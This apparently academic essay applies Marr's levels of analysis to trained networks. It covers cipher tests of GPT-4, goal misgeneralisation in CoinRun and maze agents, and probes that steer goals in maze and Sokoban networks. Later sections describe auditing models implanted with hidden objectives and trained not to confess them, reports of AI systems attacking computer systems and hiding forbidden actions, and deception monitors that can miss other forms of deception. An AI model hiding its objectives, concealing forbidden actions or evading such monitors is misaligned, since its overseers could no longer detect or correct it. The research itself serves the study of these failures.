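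Anderson described a problem by the system's goal, its environment and the limits on what it can compute. The limits can change which solution is best. Suppose every shop in a town sells a certain kettle for either £20 or £30, with equal probability, and the first shop a shopper visits charges £30. Trying another shop would save £5 on average. If the shopper values the time for the trip at £6, the best plan is to buy the kettle at once. An analyst who ignored the value of that time would call this a mistake.

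Resource-rational analysis treats thinking as something that uses up time and memory. It often explains behaviour better than a model of an ideal thinker with no such limits. But the limits are facts about the mechanism, so an analyst who includes them is no longer working only at the computational level.

### Reward in a game-playing agent

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied Marr's levels to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. They described its computational-level goal as choosing actions that maximise reward, and expressed this goal with the Bellman equation. In this equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. For the cleaning robot, the value of moving to the dock is the reward of 1 plus half the value of staying there, which is 2.

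The algorithmic level is the procedure for learning such values. After each move, DQN adjusts its estimate of the move's value towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next move. The implementational level includes the layout of the network and the software that trains it.

Hamrick and Mohamed use the levels to clarify the complaint that DQN does not really know what a ball or a paddle is. One answer is that DQN's objective is to score points, so anyone who wants it to learn about objects should include them in the objective. Another is that the network may be poorly suited to representing objects. People who argue about the complaint without saying which they mean will be arguing about different things.

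However, their account describes the learning program better than the network it produces. Once training stops, the network only turns screen images into estimated values for the possible moves. It no longer adjusts anything to increase its reward, and its choices may or may not still aim at reward in an unfamiliar game.

Hamrick and Mohamed also analyse a hospital tool that predicts when patients will get worse. They give its computational goal as improving patients' outcomes, which is the tool's task. Its training objective would presumably be accurate prediction. So they place a training objective at the top level in one example and a task in the other.

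### Ciphers and the next word

Language models are a better test of the method because people use them for many tasks other than the main one they were trained on, predicting the next word. McCoy and colleagues argued that the models' mistakes should still reflect that training.

One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Every shift uses the same kind of addition, so anyone who can undo one should be able to undo the others.

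McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better on common shifts than on rare ones, because they had seen more examples. They also predicted better results when the correct answer was a likely piece of English. To explain why, they used Bayes' theorem, by which the best guess is the output that maximises

P(input | output) · P(output).

Suppose a message begins "Are dogs", but a model decodes it imperfectly. The model assigns the coded letters of the second word a probability 20 times as high if that word is "dogs" as if it is "they". But "they" follows "Are" 100 times as often as "dogs" does, so "they" comes out 5 times as probable. A model that decoded perfectly would rule out "they" regardless of the frequencies. McCoy and colleagues claim only that this calculation describes the problem the models have to solve, not that the models perform it.

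The prediction of errors therefore depends on the model having learned the cipher imperfectly, as well as on its objective. A perfect next-word predictor would decode unlikely sentences correctly too, whenever the text went on to give the answer.

In 2023 the results for GPT-4 were striking:

| Exercise | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a news sentence | 82% (shift of 1) | 2% (shift of 2) |
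| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (jumbled words) |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% (likely sentence) | 11% (jumbled words) |
| Join letters from a list of words | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |

Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the internet. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three shifts and less than 3% on each of the other 22. Their frequency online is the most plausible explanation for why the model could manage shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2.

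Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% on sorting them in descending order. So GPT-4 probably had trouble with reverse alphabetical order because that order is rare, not because it has a general difficulty with sorting backwards.

GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which did not fit this explanation because 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues sampled. They suggested that GPT-4's training text might have contained a different mix of documents, which may be right, but they could not check.

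### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was additionally trained to solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version. The preview did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

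The gap between common and rare exercises had almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when joining the first letters of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, though it wrote far more intermediate text for the second letters. Some of the gap returned on harder tests. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

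By 2025 the best reasoning models were no longer much better at common shifts than at rarer ones. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 25 seven-letter words for each of the 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 615 of the 625 words (98.4%). Even if all ten errors fell on the 22 rarer shifts, its accuracy on those was above 98%. GPT-4o, which lacked the additional training, got 79.5%. The words were all likely ones, so the test does not show whether unlikely answers still caused more errors.

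McCoy and colleagues regard o1's results as consistent with their approach, because training in reasoning explains the improvement and training in next-word prediction explains the remaining errors. They conclude that an analyst has to consider every kind of training a system received. That seems right, but it makes the method less useful for prediction. Nobody could calculate how strongly each kind of training would affect o1, so a larger or smaller gap would have fitted their approach equally well.

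### Which ideal?

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) turn this approach into a general programme in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They place the training objective at the computational level because people define it explicitly, which makes it one of the few things about a language model that researchers understand well. They also compare models with ideal standards, such as the rules of probability.

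For any two events A and B, the following sum should be zero:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6, wind 0.5, both together 0.4 and at least one of them 0.8. The last figure should be 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, so the four judgements cannot all be right. GPT-4's judgements broke such rules systematically, and in much the same way as people's do. Ku and colleagues suggest using departures from an ideal as clues to the algorithm.

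A model can violate the rules of probability and still do well on its training objective. People wrote most of the text that GPT-4 learned to predict, and their judgements of probability are often inconsistent. A model that predicted such text perfectly would reproduce the inconsistencies. An analyst would then have to decide whether to treat the problem the model solves as predicting text or as judging probabilities consistently.

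The method can also be used in reverse, to infer a model's expectations from its behaviour. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which models are given random strings of letters and asked which shift produced them. Every shift is equally plausible, so any consistent preference must come from the model. Such a preference could reveal something about the training text, but it would not show what objective the model was pursuing, if any.

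### Fitting an ideal afterwards

Psychologists have argued for years about whether explanations of this kind are too easy to produce. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that they are, because an analyst who can choose a person's goals, prior beliefs and limits after seeing the data can nearly always find a combination that makes the behaviour look optimal. The complete class theorem gives much the same result for decision rules.

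Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use these models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* later accused some neuroscientists of moving between Marr's levels to avoid having their claims tested. According to the paper, they present the brain as carrying out Bayesian inference, but when asked for evidence of this in neurons, they retreat to the claim that inference merely describes the problem.

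The objection is weaker for trained networks than for people, because a laboratory can look up its loss function and training data, while nobody can look up what evolution rewarded. McCoy and colleagues also measured how common each cipher was by counting examples in web text, which left them less freedom to adjust their explanation afterwards. They did adjust it for the shift of 13, but they were guessing about data that they could not see and that an analyst inside the company that trained the model could have checked.

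### Systems with no tidy description

Some systems may have no neat computational description. In *Letting Structure Emerge* (2010), James McClelland and colleagues argued that thought and language emerge from many simple processes, and that the tidy structures in computational theories are often misleading abstractions.

In the English past tense, for example, "walk" becomes "walked" by a rule and "go" becomes "went" as an exception, but "keep" becomes "kept" and "sleep" becomes "slept", which are irregular and still follow a pattern. A network can learn all of these from examples with the same set of weights. A theorist who divides the verbs into rules and exceptions may be drawing a distinction that doesn't exist in the network.

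Marr had allowed for something similar in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977), where he wrote that some problems might be solved by many processes acting at once, whose interaction is its own simplest description. His example was protein folding. He wanted researchers to look for a neater theory first but accepted that there might not be one.

Ku and colleagues answer that an ideal can be useful even when a system only roughly approximates it. The cipher tests support this. GPT-4 may have had no tidy procedure for decoding, but McCoy and colleagues still predicted which messages it would get wrong. Such predictions can succeed if the ideal merely captures a tendency in the model's behaviour, so they don't show that the model contains anything like Bayes' theorem, let alone the goal of predicting text.

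### Locating sounds and recognising objects

The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow once admired Marr's levels and now thinks neuroscientists rely on them too much. He debated the levels with Máté Lengyel at a 2019 symposium in Marr's memory, and both later published their arguments. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*, Pillow (2024) accepts that starting from the problem has worked for fairly simple tasks, such as locating a sound.

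In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain compares the times at which a sound reaches the two ears by delaying one signal. For example, if a sound reaches a barn owl's right ear 66 microseconds before the left, the two signals would arrive together at a cell whose path from the right ear is 66 microseconds slower than its path from the left. Cells with other delays would respond to other directions. Evidence of such circuits came only long after his proposal.

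Pillow argues that the same approach failed for recognising objects. The problem is hard even to state usefully, since no short definition separates all pictures of chairs from all other pictures. Marr's theory built up from edges and blobs to a sketch of the visible surfaces. Pillow calls these ideas dead ends for computer vision, and networks that learned from large collections of pictures overtook them. Pillow adds that neuroscientists discovered many important things by examining data without a computational theory that predicted them, such as the grid cells that help an animal keep track of its location.

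Lengyel defended the levels in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*. According to *Blueprints of the Mind*, he favours a pluralistic approach that extends Marr's original insight to present-day neuroscience. This would leave room for the data-driven work Pillow wants, though Pillow's complaint is partly about which work researchers consider superior.

Pillow's example is strong evidence against deriving a solution by hand. It is weaker evidence against starting from the task, because engineers who train a network to recognise chairs also start from the task. They specify it with labelled pictures and a loss, and training finds the solution. This gives them a working network, but they may know the training objective exactly and still have no idea how the network recognises a chair.

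### When the coin moved

Knowing the training objective exactly may not be enough to tell what a network pursues. The standard example is the CoinRun network, which usually ran past the coin after Langosco and colleagues moved it.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in unfamiliar surroundings remains competent but appears to pursue something other than the reward that trained it. The CoinRun agent still dodged obstacles, and used this ability to reach the wrong place. If it had got stuck or fallen into a pit, it would only have lost its skill.

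The researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going.

The agent's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave much higher estimates near the end of the level than elsewhere. On average, a visible coin did not discernibly change these estimates. When the wall was passable, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached it, but the agent kept moving right. The critic's estimates therefore favoured a different goal from the agent's movements, and neither favoured the coin.

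The critic helps train the agent but does not choose its moves, so an investigator who took the critic's estimates for the agent's goal would be mistaken. It would be a similar mistake to treat a stored score that the corridor robot never used as the robot's goal.

In another of their games, a mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way, even though the reward during training had not favoured colour over shape.

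It can be harder to tell whether an agent has misgeneralised than these examples suggest. The agent in *CoinRun* learned from 100,000 levels and still collected the coin in 59.13% of them when it was moved. But a crude program that ignored the coin and only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent probably collected most of its coins just because they were in its way.

The formal definition by Langosco and colleagues requires that the agent's reward be low and that its movements be more probable for a system that pursues some reward than for one that follows an arbitrary rule. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never specifies what counts as low. The definition depends only on behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing a goal.

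### Ties and near-ties

A defender of rational analysis could say that the CoinRun result is unsurprising. Anderson's method takes the environment into account, and in the training levels going right and going for the coin were equally good solutions. The method correctly implies that the agent would learn some behavior that earned the reward in those levels.

This is a fair defence, but it leaves open which solution the agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour objectives that are easier to learn, for instance because they use simpler features or offer more frequent feedback. Running right is plausibly such an objective, but this is a rule of thumb, and if the agent had learned to chase coins, someone could have said that a bright round coin was the simpler feature. Bowers and Davis's objection therefore applies here even though the reward was known.

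The solutions need not be exactly tied. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese is in the top left corner in 990 of 1,000 training levels, a mouse that always runs to that corner averages at least 0.99 points, at most 0.01 below the best possible score. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may therefore produce this mouse. Yet the mouse could fail completely in a maze where the cheese is always elsewhere.

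Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. Ordinary training can end with the wrong objective when the levels that distinguish it from the intended one are rare. The proof doesn't establish how often this will happen, but their experiments give some idea. In the corner maze, agents continued to misgeneralise until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese outside the corner. In a similar maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, agents learned to go for the cheese and not the dish when the two were apart in about 1% of the levels.

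In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels had greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level also learned to go for coins anywhere, including parts of the level where they had never seen one. The amount of variety an agent needs evidently depends on the game, and nobody could have worked it out from the reward alone.

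Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to remedy this by choosing levels adversarially. A second program looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and training concentrates on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program will favour mazes with the cheese far from the corner. They proved that an agent within a small margin of the best result under this method is also within that margin on any mixture of the available levels.

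Real versions of the method only approximate this ideal. In the corner maze, they succeeded when just 1% of the original levels were revealing. But a program that could only reuse or slightly alter existing levels had no revealing levels to build on if the original set contained none. In a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best possible score was inaccurate.

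The reward for cheese was the same in all these runs, and only the choice of levels differed. One could count that choice as part of the training objective, since it affects the average reward that training is meant to raise. This fuller description would predict the agent's behaviour better, but seeking cheese and seeking the corner would still earn almost the same average reward if the levels that distinguish them were rare. If training gives a network its function, the corner-seeking mouse still has the function of finding cheese, but performs it badly.

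All of this is consistent with the mechanism determining which objective the network pursues. Mice that go to different places in the same maze must have different weights, even if they were trained with the same reward. The weights therefore contain information about where a mouse will go that the reward does not. Researchers discovered the difference by moving the cheese, which was easy because they already suspected that the corner mattered. Without that suspicion, they would have had to examine the network's internals to find out that the corner mattered.

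## Searching for goals inside trained networks

The strongest argument that a network's mechanism determines its objective applies to networks that represent their goals. Suppose part of a network represents an outcome, and the network uses that part to choose actions that lead to that outcome. The goal is then a fact about the network's internal structure, like its number of layers, and would stay the same if someone lost the training records or copied the network to another computer. An investigator would not have to infer the goal from the reward, which would be misleading in a case like CoinRun, or from behaviour that fits several goals.

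The corridor robot's search program has such a goal, because moving its stored score sends the robot somewhere else, whereas the lookup table has no score to move. Trained networks have no labelled scores, so an investigator needs other signs of a goal. Some internal activity should vary with the outcome across many situations. Changing that activity should redirect the system without ruining its skill. If a simulated mouse starts bumping into walls, the change has only damaged it. The system should also find another route when the usual one is blocked, because otherwise the activity might only mean "go right".

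It is harder to separate a goal from the information a system uses to pursue it. A hungry person walks to where they think the fridge is. If someone convinces them that it is in the garage, they will walk there, but their goal has not changed.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* connects research on goal representations with the distinction between syntax and semantics in linguistics and logic. In a network, one could treat a goal's syntax as a pattern of activity together with its effects on the rest of the network, and the goal's semantics as what the pattern stands for. Experimenters can test the syntax by changing the activity, but to work out the semantics they usually compare the activity with a game or text they already understand.

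### Moving the cheese inside a network

Langosco and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it was later placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the corner anyway. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) searched the network's 3.5 million weights for the goals behind this behaviour.

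The researchers began with about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse went to the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, so seeing the cheese nearby seemed to attract the mouse.

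Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that its situation determines which. The figures would also fit a single rule that weighs one attraction against another, just as someone who will walk five minutes for a free lunch, but not an hour, is weighing the lunch against the walk under the same goals. Finding separate machinery for the cheese and the corner would favour the idea of several goals, and the researchers identified circuits for the cheese.

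About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. By looking at plots, the researchers picked out 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. They then ran the network on one maze but replaced the activity in these channels with their activity from a second maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the mouse mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

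When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 values to 5.5, at a grid point corresponding to another part of the maze, the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. It still avoided walls and followed corridors, so the change had not simply broken its ability to navigate.

The edits gave only partial control over where the mouse went. The researchers calculated the typical probability of each move along the direct route to a chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.695, a mouse would follow a ten-move route exactly less than 3% of the time, though it might still arrive by a longer path. It was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from the route to the top right corner. Putting cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of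 tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

The edits change where the network places the cheese, much like persuading someone that the fridge is in the garage. The mouse's response shows that cheese attracts it. Replacing that attraction with an attraction to something else would have required changing whatever makes the later layers steer the mouse toward high values in these channels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the cheese's position steers the network, but weaker evidence that the researchers had found a separate state containing its goal.

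Before they examined the network's internals, the researchers also had pictures of the mazes, knew where the cheese had been in training, and had inferred two candidate goals from the mouse's behaviour. Without the pictures, they could have found that a pattern in the input produced a peak in channel 55, but not that the pattern was cheese.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a marked target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Doing well requires thinking ahead, which makes the game useful for studying whether a network plans.

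Several groups have studied the DRC, a type of network that runs through its three main layers three times before each move. Its designers did not program in a model of the game or a search procedure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues tested whether the network had learned to plan anyway.

They guessed that the network would store, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. They recorded 3,000 games and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict these directions from the network's activity at that square. The probes did much better than similar ones given only the board. The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps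 before starting.

The researchers then tried to change the route the network took. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one of the boxes along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. They altered its activity so that the probes would read "never" on the short route and the required direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. Altering the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of similar size.

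A plan is a series of actions, and a goal is the outcome those actions are meant to achieve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found strong evidence of a plan in a similar network. One of their probes predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they could not find an estimate of how good each plan was, or a mechanism that compared complete plans and picked the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this way. They also trained a probe to predict which target would receive a box next, which is closer to a goal than a single move is. Changing the activity that this probe read changed the player's actions as intended in 4.6% of cases on average, compared with 49.3% for a probe that predicted the direction of a box.

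When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it, as one would expect if the plan served a further goal. The researchers also mention a less interesting explanation. They had altered the activity at only one square, so parts of the original plan could have remained elsewhere and restored the rest.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's main state and found that many directly stored future moves. For example, if a box needs to go down two squares and then right two squares to reach its target, channels for "down" are active at the first two squares on its path, and channels for "right" at the next two.

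The network builds such a path from both ends. Weights that respond to the colours of boxes and targets mark a move or two beside each. Other weights copy an active move to the next square in the same direction, or more weakly to a channel for a turn, so the path grows forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights spread back along the path. This erases the path's last steps and lets another path take over. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network can abandon a bad plan without scoring each complete plan, which may be why the earlier study found no such scores.

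To check that they had found the plan, the researchers cleared what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while clearing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared does not fully explain the difference. The researchers also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network then solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

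The path-building weights begin their backward paths at targets. If the network has the general aim of getting boxes onto targets, that aim seems to lie in this starting point and in the weights that continue the path. No separate stored state represents "boxes on targets". However, the finished plan for a particular game level ends with each box on a target, so it represents that outcome as well as steering the player towards it. This is the best example of a represented goal in any of these game-playing networks. An investigator could test this further by making the weights that detect targets respond to another colour. If the same machinery then pushed boxes onto squares of that colour, the change would have replaced the goal and kept the planner, as one can do with the corridor program.

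Both groups relied on knowing Sokoban. Bush and colleagues chose what to look for before they trained a probe, and they labelled each square by what the player later did there. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by comparing them with boards, and still could not interpret 21 of them. But the path-extending weights encode how each move changes a position, so someone who had never seen Sokoban could infer from them that things move one square at a time in four directions. They would need more than the weights to learn that some of those things are boxes.

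### Auditing language models

Researchers who study a language model usually have no short list of goals to test, and do not know whether the model has any goals. They can check how well their methods work by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking investigators to find it. Someone then knows the right answer, as with Jonas and Kording's chip. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 project that did this in a blind auditing game and analysed eight auditing techniques.

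Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from the language model Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, because a single planted objective might be unusually easy or hard to find. They planted 14 behaviours across these models, including flattery, inventing citations, opposing the regulation of AI and secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. Because the models often revealed their behaviour when asked, the researchers then trained them not to, using a milder or a stronger method.

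The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools. Some tools only changed how it questioned the target, while others let it read or alter the target's internal activity.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
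|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages written by the target in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the target had to accept | 51.6% |
| A change to internal activity meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful methods used an additional language model to write a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations.

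The three best methods also get their information from the weights, since an unfinished document is just another input to the model, so the comparison is not evidence that goals are absent from networks. It shows that, with current tools, running a language model is usually a better way to discover a planted behaviour than examining its activity. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence and still not help, because the investigator used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or did not turn it into a hypothesis.

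Succeeding in these audits also doesn't require finding a represented goal. A model could flatter people because some internal state represents pleasing them, or because it learned a habit of writing compliments, and the guess "it flatters people" would be correct either way. A secret loyalty sounds more like a goal, but correctly guessing which loyalty was planted would not show how the model produces the behaviour.

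The investigators had considerable outside help. They knew that someone had planted a behaviour, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had learned in training which behaviours people worry about. The researchers had also developed their tools on 12 of the models, knowing what was planted in each. An ordinary language model may have no single hidden behaviour to find, and nobody can check the guesses against a known answer.

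Training data can also provide clues, though newer methods may reduce the need for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an automated test on a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

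The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked important findings by other methods. The tool also has its own knowledge of the world. The describing model starts as a copy of the target, so it already connects patterns of activity with English words, and the investigator does not have to work out those connections from the weights.

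### Reading a task from raw weights

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard think the search for goals inside networks rests on a mistake. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard then tested whether other classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable test, both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance.

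Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not directly encode goals. They argue that so many different sets of weights can serve one goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. They acknowledge that the classifiers' biases might explain the result, but think this is less likely because both kinds of classifier failed.

A small example shows why the fault may still lie with the classifiers. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a second weight b. It answers "red" if abx is positive and "blue" if it is negative. The red points are to the right of zero in one task and to the left in the other. Networks trained on the first task will have weights with the same sign, such as 1 and 1, or −1 and −1. Those trained on the second will have weights with opposite signs.

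If we plot a against b, each task occupies two opposite quarters of the graph, as in XOR, so no straight line can separate them. A linear classifier that sees only a and b will therefore fail, but anyone can identify the task by multiplying the two numbers, or by giving the network an input of 1 and looking at the output. A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply, but if the network had many hidden units, the classifier would also have to learn which pairs of weights to multiply and how to add the products, and 1,000 examples might not be enough.

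The weights of any such network determine its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes from one class to the other. If the tasks require different boundaries, an investigator can calculate the network's boundary, or run the network on points from both tasks and count the errors. A fairer test would give the classifiers the boundary instead of the raw weights.

The two tasks might also share a boundary. If one had clouds centred on −1 and 1, and the other on −3 and 3, a network that divides points at zero would solve both, and no one could tell from its boundary which task it had trained on. This would be a real case of underdetermination, much like the two imagined CoinRun runs with identical weights, but it would concern the training objective, which is a fact about the network's past.

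In either case, the experiment provides little evidence about represented goals, because a network that sorts points into two classes has nothing that stands for an outcome to bring about. Rajcic and Søgaard were partly responding to work by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who had trained classifiers on networks' *activations*, their activity while running, to detect whether the networks were goal-directed. The maze and Sokoban studies also relied on observing and changing activations. All of these results are compatible with a failure to identify a network's task from a list of its raw weights.

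The variety of possible mechanisms still makes it hard to recover a network's goal. Two networks that seek cheese may do so in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Many circuits can also reproduce a single behaviour, which makes it even harder to say what a probe should look for. Taufeeque and colleagues did find the same kind of path channels in four other Sokoban networks, but all five networks shared one design.

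### A mouse that seeks something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard also make a philosophical argument that does not depend on the classifiers. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They think its search can still be directed towards cheese. They also mention an astronaut who thinks she is travelling to the Evening Star and is therefore travelling to Venus, since the two are the same object. They conclude that an agent's internal states may not contain its complete goal, because its environment partly defines the goal.

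One could answer as Segal answered Burge, by making the goal less specific. The mouse seeks yellow things, which in its usual surroundings are cheese. An experimenter could test this by putting a lemon in one passage and a piece of white cheese in the other. If the mouse goes to the lemon, only the description "seeks yellow things" predicts its behaviour. Anyone worried about what a network will do in unfamiliar surroundings needs that description. The other mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained faced roughly this choice, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line.

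A defender of the environmental view could say that "yellow" has the same problem as "cheese". The network receives numbers from a camera or a game, and these numbers stand for yellow only because of how the camera or game works. This seems right, but as with Burge's duplicates, it affects only what we should call the goal, because identical mice would still respond alike to the same input.

The astronaut is a less persuasive example. Her spacecraft will reach Venus whatever she calls it, so where she arrives depends on the solar system as well as on her. What she would do if she learned that the Evening Star was Venus depends on what is in her head. If her goal were to set foot on a star, she might turn back. The description that guides her is therefore a better candidate for a represented goal than the object she will reach.

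Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about detail are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece or any piece, and might want to eat it or to keep it from another mouse. Experimenters can distinguish some of these goals by swapping the cheese or adding a rival, but they cannot run every such test. Reading the mechanism would rule out more of these goals only if it contained a state for "any piece" or "before the other mouse does". A simple network may contain no such state, in which case it does not have the more detailed goal.

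Some systems that reliably reach an outcome may also do so without representing it as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task. In their reading, the mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly, because tracking progress was enough to guide them. Investigators who searched such a brain for a representation of the outcome might find none and wrongly conclude that the animal's behaviour had no direction.

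Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying agents in realistic simulations instead of measuring goal-directedness as an objective property. They accept that existing measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. Simulation also has limits, because the simulated world has to resemble the real one, where people's uses of AI systems keep changing. Researchers also have to think of a revealing situation to simulate, such as a maze with the cheese outside the corner.

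### From full explanation to nearer uses

Even if a network's goal is inside it, finding that goal by first explaining the whole network may take too long to be useful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has changed its research accordingly. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team used to concentrate on understanding networks completely, by dividing them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

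One reason to look inside a model is that its written reasoning may become a worse guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so the team wants to monitor internal activity directly. Another reason is to investigate incidents. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision.

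These questions are narrower than the question of what goals a model has. An investigator might establish that a model's activity represented its target as a simulation during an attack, without knowing what outcome the model was pursuing or whether it represented one at all. This finding would still help engineers decide what to fix.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six current directions in interpretability, and lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. That risk applies especially to monitors, since a tool that detects one internal sign of deception could reassure people about a model that deceives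 in some other way.

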